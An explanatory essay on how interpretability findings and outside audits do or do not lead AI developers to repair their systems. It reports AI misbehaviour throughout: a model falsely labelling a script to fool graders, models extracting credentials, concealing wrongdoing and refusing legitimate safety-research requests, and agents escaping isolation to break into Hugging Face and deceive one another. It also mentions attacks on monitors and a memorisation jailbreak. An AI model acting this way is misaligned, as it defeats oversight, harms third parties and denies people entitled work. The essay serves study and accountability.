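In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written reasoning didn't explain why, but the NLA descriptions did, in phrases such as "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers", which The Decoder quotes.

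A developer who believes this reading could fix the problem in at least two ways. She could improve the grader so that it checks the script for macros instead of relying on a label, which would remove the reward for this trick and leave the NLA as a check. Or she could penalise the model whenever its activations show that it is reasoning about a grader, but this would train the model against the NLA, the instrument that revealed the problem.

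Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report that Anthropic did either. But they tested whether NLA descriptions of this kind can reflect something that influences the model's answers. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a line of code in its standing instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without the line, but with it almost always chose an even one and never mentioned the reward.

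The researchers then took the NLA descriptions, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned the difference into a steering vector. Adding it at a single token made the model choose odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions had captured a cause of the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the version of the model that customers use.

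Two months later, Anthropic had still not solved the general problem of models reasoning about graders, whatever it did about the task with the macros. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reports that such reasoning is significant in both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 and that the models don't always put it into words. It introduced more detailed measurements of this reasoning.

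### Looking for the source of reckless actions

Anthropic investigated another fault of Mythos Preview in more depth. Early versions sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change. The user insisted that it had done this before, so the model searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. SAE features for security risks were active as it did so.

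The researchers looked for something inside the model that they could turn up or down to prevent destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. They took records of such actions, cut each record off just before the destructive step, and let the model continue while they steered it. Vectors for calm emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

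Other results were harder to turn into a repair. In the session with the missing credentials, the researchers steered with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model searched for credentials less whether they weakened or strengthened the feature. It carried on by ordinary means when the feature was weakened and refused when it was strengthened. In other situations, strengthening such a feature moderately made the bad action more common, and only strong steering suppressed it. Anthropic suspects that these features represent both the idea of the action and the fact that it is wrong. A developer who chose a feature by its label and guessed how strongly to steer could make the fault worse.

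To test whether post-training had caused the behaviour, the researchers had the final model and a version from before post-training continue the same interrupted transcripts. Cheating and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while destructive actions and concealment were slightly less common. The researchers struggled to explain these changes through internal mechanisms, partly because the effect of a given feature often changed during training. A plain text search of the training data for phrases and commands the model had used worked better, and sometimes found data that had specifically rewarded the behaviour.

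This agrees with the hidden-motive experiment, in which agents that could search the right training data hardly needed to look at activations. It also suggests that removing or changing the data would be a simple repair. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the investigation whether anyone did this. It believes the reckless actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, and it has not seen that version cover up its wrongdoing, as earlier versions did in a few cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic calls the final model "greatly improved" but does not claim that reckless and deceptive behaviour has disappeared.

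### Repairs that started from behaviour

The record is fuller for deference to governments. Anthropic noticed that some Claude models answered political questions differently depending on the language. When asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only the official position. To measure this, staff asked the models controversial questions in English and in a local language, and had another model rate each answer from 1 (opposed to the government's position) to 10 (in full agreement with it).

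Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 deferred considerably more in the local languages. Anthropic changed its training to make the answers more consistent, and the gap was much smaller in Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that it grew slightly again in Opus 4.6. Measuring the gap and changing the training did not require access to activations. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training change narrowed the gap.

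Activations played a part, though apparently a late one, in a case where models refused to help with safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told Anthropic that the Claude 4.5 models refused some of its requests for research help. Anthropic reproduced the problem and tried to correct it in Opus 4.6. The refusal rate on a set of reasonable requests fell from around 60% to 14%.

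The published activation readings come from Opus 4.6, so they explain the refusals that remained after the repair, and there is no sign that they guided it. In one case, a user asked for help making safety tests more realistic, so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Features for harmful requests and deception became active while Opus 4.6 was still reading the message. It refused, saying the work would undermine safety tests. That reason made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was an excuse, but the readings suggest that the model did classify the request as harmful. A developer could use this finding in the next repair, for example by training the model on legitimate requests that sound suspicious.

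A fault can become much rarer without being repaired, so a large drop after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude invented instructions to play down animal welfare for the benefit of a fictitious company, Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4.6, later given a prompt in the same format, sometimes referred to these instructions even though nobody had given them to it. Anthropic did nothing to fix this, yet the final version did it much more rarely, and the original test prompt no longer produced it at all.

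If Anthropic had removed some suspicious data in the meantime, the fall would have looked like a successful fix. The language switching and the reckless actions could have faded in the same way. Descriptions of the final model's activations still mentioned Jones Foods, so the association remained after the behaviour had largely gone.

### Changes to the tests

Looking inside has had a clearer effect on how Anthropic tests its models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. For Opus 4.6, researchers computed a steering vector representing the idea of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations while rerunning the safety tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. With steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 did without it, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour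 stayed close to zero in tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

Anthropic took this as evidence that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse if it were much less aware of being tested. The test is useful but not conclusive, because the steering reduced the signs of awareness without removing them. In the blackmail test, descriptions of the model's activations still often mentioned an evaluation when its written reasoning almost never did.

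Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used NLAs to look for signs of evaluation awareness at 50 random tokens in each response across 16 evaluations. On 10 of them, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in writing. For comparison, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers plan to include this check in future audits before release.

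Anthropic also monitors SAE features during training. Features that represent being tested activated for a genuine reason in roughly one in a thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning. Some of these transcripts revealed defects in the training tasks, including an empty database and a false theorem. A developer can fix such tasks without training against the features used to find them, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it fixed these.

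The most drastic change to a release in either card was Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release and offer it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic gives the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities as the main reason, and testers can discover that ability by watching what the model does, without looking inside it.

### Monitors in products

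A developer can also use a model's internals in the software around it, without changing the model. Google has deployed probes to monitor Gemini, and the Japanese company Rakuten uses them to detect personal data. The model computes its activations anyway, so a simple probe adds only one multiplication for each number in an activation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software can block the answer, remove the personal data or send the conversation to a slower, more accurate check.

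An NLA takes far more compute to run than a probe because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens of output. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so for now they are useful for investigating a few conversations, while probes are better suited to constant use.

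Monitors are easier to judge than repairs in one respect, because adding a probe doesn't change the model. A developer can score the same conversations with and without the probe. With labelled examples, she can count how many problems the probe catches and how many harmless messages it flags. She has to repeat the test for each new model, since the probe may not fit the new model's activations.

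According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also planned to use steering as a safeguard in a product. It announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and use steering, without telling the user, so that the model would not help develop competing frontier models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours. Users who trigger the safeguard now see that a different model, Opus 4.8, is answering. The secrecy was a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because users can't report the safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it altered their answers.

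### Which cases reach the public

Companies choose which investigations to describe, and readers rarely learn how many others there were. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts from Opus 4.6 and look for worrying behaviour. The published analysis of language switching covers five conversations, and the analysis of cover-ups in Mythos Preview covers two. If a company investigated 40 unusual readings, found the cause of four and published only those four, its tools would seem to work every time when they had worked in a tenth of cases.

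Anthropic publishes some failures, such as its difficulty identifying the particular internal mechanisms through which post-training affects reckless actions. It also reports faults that remain in models it sells, which a company interested only in advertising would leave out. But its own staff built the tools, chose the examples and judged the results, and other Claude models did much of the grading.

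Anthropic may also have made repairs that it didn't report, which would make it look less effective than it is. A company has reasons not to describe its training data in detail, and correcting an answer key is too routine to deserve a paragraph in a system card. Confirming unreported repairs would require the training records from before and after each finding, which only the developer's staff can currently see.

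## Do outside audits lead developers to change their systems?

Outsiders rarely see a company's training records, but anyone who can use a product can test it, publish the results and test it again after the company responds. Researchers did this with commercial face classifiers in 2017 and 2018, and their two rounds are still the best-measured case of what happens to a system after an outside audit.

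### Face classifiers, tested twice

For a study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its classifier as Face++. The classifiers guessed from a photograph of a face whether the person was a man or a woman. In some widely used test collections, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so even a high error rate on those faces barely affected the average. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. In May 2017, they ran the photographs through each product, as any paying customer could, and counted the errors separately by skin type and sex.

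The Gender Shades results came out in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test from August 2018, which also covered Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not named. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
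|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7 |

All three named companies had released new versions by the second test, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates on lighter-skinned men hardly changed because they were already low. The fault was visible only when results were broken down by group. Microsoft's average error rate in 2017 was 6.2%, but its product was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five.

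In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos were still making about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the companies named in the audit had made fifteen months earlier. This suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 35% in May 2017, it fell by less than 4 points while IBM's fell by almost 18, and the audit probably had a large effect. If it was 50%, it fell by about 19 points, slightly more than IBM's, without any audit naming Amazon.

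Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random from those that had escaped attention. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition for police work, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos, at least, already knew about the problem.

The timing is another reason to doubt that publicity prompted the changes. The researchers had sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the press coverage. IBM released its new version 66 days after that date, only two weeks after the coverage began, so it must have started work before the coverage. It may have been reacting to the private warning and the prospect of bad press, or it may already have been working on an improvement. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days.

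The second test also checked the companies' claims about their own systems. IBM built its own version of the photograph collection and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but the outside test found 16.97%. Most of the gap is probably because IBM counted only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99% confident, whereas a customer who used every answer would have seen the higher error rate.

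The companies made a narrow repair. They improved how well their products guessed a person's sex, which was what the audit had measured. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program. The companies made more drastic changes in June 2020, after large protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Gender Shades had helped draw attention to the problem, but many other people had also done so by then.

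### What outputs reveal about a cause

Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so they could show which people the classifiers failed on but not why. IBM and Microsoft implied in public statements that they had fixed the problem with more varied training data, though neither published exactly what it had changed. A developer who has the training data and learns that a product fails on darker-skinned women can easily guess to check that data first.

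In the second test, Microsoft's new version correctly classified 98.5% of the darker-skinned women, so the photographs contained enough information. This ruled out an explanation some people had wondered about, that photographs of darker-skinned faces were too badly lit to classify.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for this kind of audit. It treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor needs and lists several advantages: the results show how the system actually behaves, the same test works on any kind of model, and auditors can try inputs that no user has sent. Auditors could compare the companies' very different classifiers because all of them accepted the same photographs.

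Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. With a model's weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, study parts of the model separately and retrain it to see what it can do. With documents and training data, the auditor can examine how the developer built the system and target tests better. They also think black-box results do little to help a developer fix a fault.

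Gender Shades is a counterexample to that last point, but it was a favourable case for black-box testing because the auditors knew which groups to compare. With the horse classifier, researchers needed a heatmap to notice the line of text, though they could then confirm its effect using only edited pictures. So outputs are much more useful for testing a suspected cause than for suggesting one.

Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies were even harder, because no number of prompts could have revealed the mismatched pairs in the training data. In the hidden-motive experiment, searching the right documents helped the auditing agents far more than reading activations did. These findings support Casper and colleagues more strongly on data and documents than on activations, at least with the tools that auditors have now.

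Evaluators who can't see a developer's documents have to take the developer's word for what is in them. When METR measured the abilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, many of the checks on its result depended on assurances from the company. One assurance was that OpenAI had no reason to think the model was especially likely to hide its abilities from evaluators. An auditor with access to the training records could have looked for such reasons directly.

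### Seventeen recommendations

Developers rarely publish how much outside advice they take, but METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) contains one of the few counts. Before OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, it retrained copies to find out whether someone with bad intentions could make the model dangerous in biology or hacking. The question was urgent because a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the experiments were expensive, so the company asked outsiders to criticise its methods rather than repeat the experiments.

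METR read a draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model. It then made 17 recommendations:

| Subject | Recommended | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

These figures are METR's and add up to eight adopted recommendations, while OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR and OpenAI may have classified one recommendation differently, since METR considers one of its six most urgent requests only partly met.

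The adopted recommendations improved the evidence about the model. For example, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of a biology test because the older version had overestimated their performance. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test, so that the retrained copies would better approximate the worst case. These changes did not alter the model that people could download. The only recommendation that might have changed it concerned a safeguard, and METR had given it low priority.

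OpenAI's rules for the review made this outcome likely. Recommendations had to concern the tests and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The unresolved request was for clear criteria for calling a model highly dangerous. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were. Without knowing those thresholds, an outsider can't check whether a test result should have stopped a release.

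### After the break-in at Hugging Face

A more recent inquiry examined far more of a developer's private records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

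They read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The inquiry therefore relied on written reasoning and not on activations.

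OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the inquiry went on. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers' first two reports pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set.

The reasoning affected the diagnosis. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 of them took part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the program that scored them worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had already found a shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Someone who saw only the break-in would probably think that the agents wanted the answers to their test, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,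 METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it that way.

These two accounts suggest different fixes. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can store the answers more securely. If agents already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer, that would do little, but the developer could remove the impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting that a task can't be done.

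The diagnosis has weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave an innocent description of its malicious change to someone else's code. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had faked as an experiment, although the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious.

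The agreed scope also left out the questions that matter most for fixing the behaviour: how it had arisen in training, how OpenAI could correct it, and whether the company's planned changes would work. METR had proposed a fuller inquiry in July. According to The Decoder, it would examine the motives behind an incident and how training and deployment had produced them, and independent researchers would ideally conduct or at least review it.

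### Which changes came from the inquiry

OpenAI published its own findings and a long list of changes on the same day that the outside researchers published theirs. The table lists some of the changes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside the scope of the outside inquiry.

| Change at OpenAI | Problem it addresses | Did the outside inquiry cover the problem? |
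|---|---|---|
| Rewards for stopping or asking when a task is broken | Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Yes |
| Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Agents took on one another's goals | Yes |
| Stricter isolation and less internet access | Agents got out of their test environments | Partly |
| Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests | Existing monitors were not running on these tests | No |
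| Clearer rules for raising an alarm | Staff had noticed warning signs in late May | No |

The inquiry could have prompted only some of these changes. In its technical report, OpenAI says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", but doesn't credit any particular change to it. OpenAI also says that many of its methods for improving the models' behaviour were in development well before the incident.

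OpenAI could also have found the main causes on its own. It had the training records and used them to track how often agents misbehaved over a training run. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common, and training had rewarded some of them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased, which OpenAI believes was a side effect of training agents to work together. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone who saw that figure would think of repairing or removing the impossible tasks.

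None of OpenAI's changes can be confidently traced to the outside inquiry, though it may have influenced them. Before publication, while OpenAI was still investigating, the researchers gave it private reports with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To establish an influence, somebody would have to compare OpenAI's plans before and after it read those reports.

OpenAI has published some evidence that its changes would help. It estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In another early experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI made these estimates itself, after studying the incident closely and improving its monitors with that incident in mind.

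In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had attacked Anthropic's equivalent system in March, also with some success. As with the face classifiers, an evaluator can test the system again after a repair, repeating the same attack to see whether the monitor now catches it.

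### Evaluators inside the company

The researchers came to OpenAI after an incident and stayed only temporarily. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which the evaluators' tasks include reporting incidents, checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and assessing both its training process and the finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.

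Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its own conclusions. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to redact information in categories they agreed on beforehand.

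Under this arrangement, evaluators could answer some of the questions that Anthropic's system cards leave open. If they can follow training, they could find out whether the company deleted the mismatched prompts and answers behind the foreign-language replies, and whether that fixed the fault. They could also count the investigations that produced no results. But the team may not spend its time on such questions, since METR mostly studies severe risks and has six people to cover a whole company.

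Other evaluators get less, and Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic will sort them into three tiers by their access and whether they need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially, but Accenture is a business partner and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it from within.

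OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. Goodfire specialises in reading activations, which contracted auditors have seldom been able to do.

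Gyges, writing before the terms were public, is much more sceptical about METR's role at Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company. The more important objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors act for a government.

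Auditors can be useful even without authority over a company. Buolamwini and Gebru had none over IBM or Microsoft, and both companies changed their products. But they needed only a customer account and could publish whatever they found without losing anything. An embedded evaluator who embarrasses the company may not be invited back, and other companies may decide not to invite anyone. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

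### Who can require a change

Neither these arrangements nor the White House accord of September 2026 obliges a developer to fix what an evaluator finds, though a developer that changes nothing may look bad. The accord's signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that promise. But the accord is voluntary, and according to Tom's Guide, the companies still largely decide what outsiders may see, which risks they examine and what the public learns.

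Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026.

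These powers come closer to those of a bank supervisor, but the Commission can't use them to order any improvement it likes. It can require a developer to meet the Act's existing obligations. It can use an evaluation to demand that a developer reduce a risk only if it has a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the EU. Agents that break into other companies might qualify, but flattery or an occasional reply in the wrong language almost certainly would not, so the developer still decides whether to fix such faults.

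## What stops findings from changing a system?

Developers may leave a fault in place even when they know its cause and want to fix it, because the people who understand it have no power to change the system, or because the repair would cost too much or break something else. Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest that explanations tend to reach only the engineers who asked for them.

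### Who uses explanations at work

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools and mostly wanted help with debugging. The other thirty or so described how their organisations explained individual predictions. The main users of these explanations were the engineers who trained the models, who used them to check before release that a model relied on sensible inputs. The people affected by the predictions seldom saw the explanations.

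One company helped lenders assess credit risk. Before a model went into use, risk analysts reviewed how much each input contributed to its predictions. Loan officers could also see these contributions, but the company had not yet shown them to applicants as the reasons for a decision. Explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, so some organisations had experts vet them first. Sometimes they disagreed because the model had learned a spurious correlation. An engineer can treat that as a bug, but a lender would be unlikely to want to give it as the reason for rejecting an applicant.

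An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, but the calculation was too slow for customer service. When the company let the calculation finish, many of the influential examples turned out to be outliers. These drivers were unusual enough to affect everybody's premium, so a customer would have learned almost nothing about her own from seeing them.

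One company that monitored drivers by video used heatmaps to find a problem that its engineers could design around. The heatmaps showed that its detector for raised cheeks was using the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. To limit such shortcuts, the company trained separate networks to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then used a simple model to combine their outputs into a judgement of drowsiness. But its engineers could study heatmaps only one video at a time, and they found no useful way to summarise them for 100 million frames.

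### Between the explanation and the repair

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists or machine learning engineers, from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. The interviewees used explanations to find faults, support decisions and win over colleagues. Many said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority. An explanation can achieve that, for example by satisfying the compliance department, even if nobody changes the model.

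When a model misbehaved in use, the fault could lie in the model or in the software that supplied its data. One lead data scientist said the "grueling part" was working out which was at fault and then finding the right people to fix it. A data engineer at a bank said it could take days just to see the results of a rerun on two years of data. Some tools were also unstable. A data scientist in finance tried LIME, which estimates each input's importance by varying the inputs slightly, and got very different results from one run to the next.

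Even a stable and correct explanation may not help the person who has to act on it. A data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 inputs, or even for the top ten if they couldn't do anything about those inputs. She needed several discussions with doctors to choose the few worth showing.

A repair to one model can also disrupt other systems in the company. A manager responsible for more than fifty models told Hong and colleagues that such systems are often interconnected, so her team had to check that a new model didn't break anything for others who used it. Suppose a bank's fraud model sends its scores to another program, which freezes any account that scores above 0.8. If a repair makes the scores more accurate but slightly higher on average, the second program will freeze more accounts even though it hasn't changed.

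Both groups of researchers spoke mainly to people who build or manage models, so they can report why an organisation didn't show its explanations to loan applicants or patients, but not whether the applicants or patients would have found them useful.

### What has changed since 2020

Explanation tools have become more common at work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that since 2023 practitioners have adopted ready-made toolkits and customized them to show what matters to their own colleagues or customers. Before then, they often had to build everything themselves.

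Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed five academics and ten people in industry for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them had used LIME, SHAP or both to explain programs that process text. Eleven of the fifteen said their methods weren't sufficient for their purposes. They complained about high demands on computing power and memory, slow results and unmaintained software libraries. The rise of large language models had made these problems worse, because the usual methods were impractical on models of that size.

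Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations.

| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Explanations helped moderately or significantly | 26 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 |
| Didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 15 |
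| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 |
| Assumed that explanations were faithful to the model, or didn't check | 8 |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. The survey only partly supports this, since three-quarters of respondents said explanations had helped. But people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and Kaur and colleagues found that people can like a tool they misread. The survey measured opinions, and nobody counted how many explanations led to a change in a model.

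These samples are small and differ from the earlier ones, so they can't establish a trend. But they include the same complaints as in 2019 and 2020 about checking explanations, presenting them to users and fitting them into daily work.

Many people who build products on language models no longer train the model themselves. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 such people, who write prompts and build existing models into products. If a fault comes from the model's training data, people in that position can work around it with a prompt or report it to the developer, but they can't remove it.

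### What inspection and repair cost

Reading an activation while the model runs costs little, but keeping activations for later study is another matter. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. For every token, the developer would have to store

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

The activations for a million tokens (a hundred long conversations) would fill about 262 gigabytes, while the text itself would take up around four megabytes. Storing the activations from only one layer reduces the total to about 8 gigabytes, but the fault may be readable only at another layer, as in the search for the hidden motive. The developer can also save just the text and recompute the activations when she needs them, but this uses more compute and requires keeping a copy of the old weights.

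*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes interpreting activations as laborious, dependent on specialists and still little used outside research.

Training one of the most advanced models is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to start over to remove one fault. The developer can instead briefly train the existing model further or leave the repair for the next one. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) see direct edits to the responsible parts of a network as a cheap alternative, but concede that these are "not yet fully practical".

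Looking inside an AI system can also reduce the data needed to train it. In a robotics experiment that Orgad and colleagues cite, researchers used influence functions to find and remove demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. They then matched or beat the best previous results with only 33% of the original data.

After any repair, the developer has to test the model again, and rare faults need many tests. Suppose a chatbot replies in the wrong language once in every 1,000 conversations. The chance that an unrepaired model gets through n conversations without a mistake is

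0.999ⁿ

If a fault appears in about one in 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it even if the repair did nothing, so a test that finds no faults is weak evidence that the repair worked. The developer needs about 3,000 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%. She also has to check that nothing else has got worse. If she runs 100 tests of other behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will seem to show damage even if the repair did none, and somebody will have to investigate them.

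Researchers may have to repeat much of their work for the next model. A probe or a set of features fitted to one model may not work on its successor, and training can make a probe unreliable even when the model's behaviour improves. Hong and colleagues found that practitioners wanted to compare each new version with the old one but had few tools for doing so. A model's inputs can change too. Some of the data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted a warning when inputs began to differ from the training data, because an explanation checked before release might no longer apply.

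Outsiders face an extra delay in learning about findings. Anthropic attributed Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies to mismatched training data, but it published this explanation three months after the model's system card. By then, it had already described a newer model, Mythos Preview.

### Why developers refuse access

Outsiders could do some of this work, but most methods for studying internals require access to the model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about the most powerful models motivate much of the research, yet researchers usually can't look inside those models.

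A developer's strongest reason to refuse access to a model's weights is that anyone who copies them has the whole model, without the filters and monitors the developer runs around it. Details of the architecture and training data are valuable to a rival even without the weights, which is presumably why Anthropic withholds its architecture from the METR staff who work inside the company.

Smaller disclosures can reveal more than they seem to. In the loan model that multiplied 26 attributes by weights and added the results, the gradient of an applicant's total is the list of weights. A bank that published that gradient as an explanation would reveal nearly the whole model.

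People in three of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied raised a related worry about privacy, because explanations can sometimes reveal training data. The insurer's explanations would have done so directly, since they consisted of other drivers' records. But withholding a model's internals doesn't fully protect the data. In one attack, people got a chatbot to reveal text it had memorised by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

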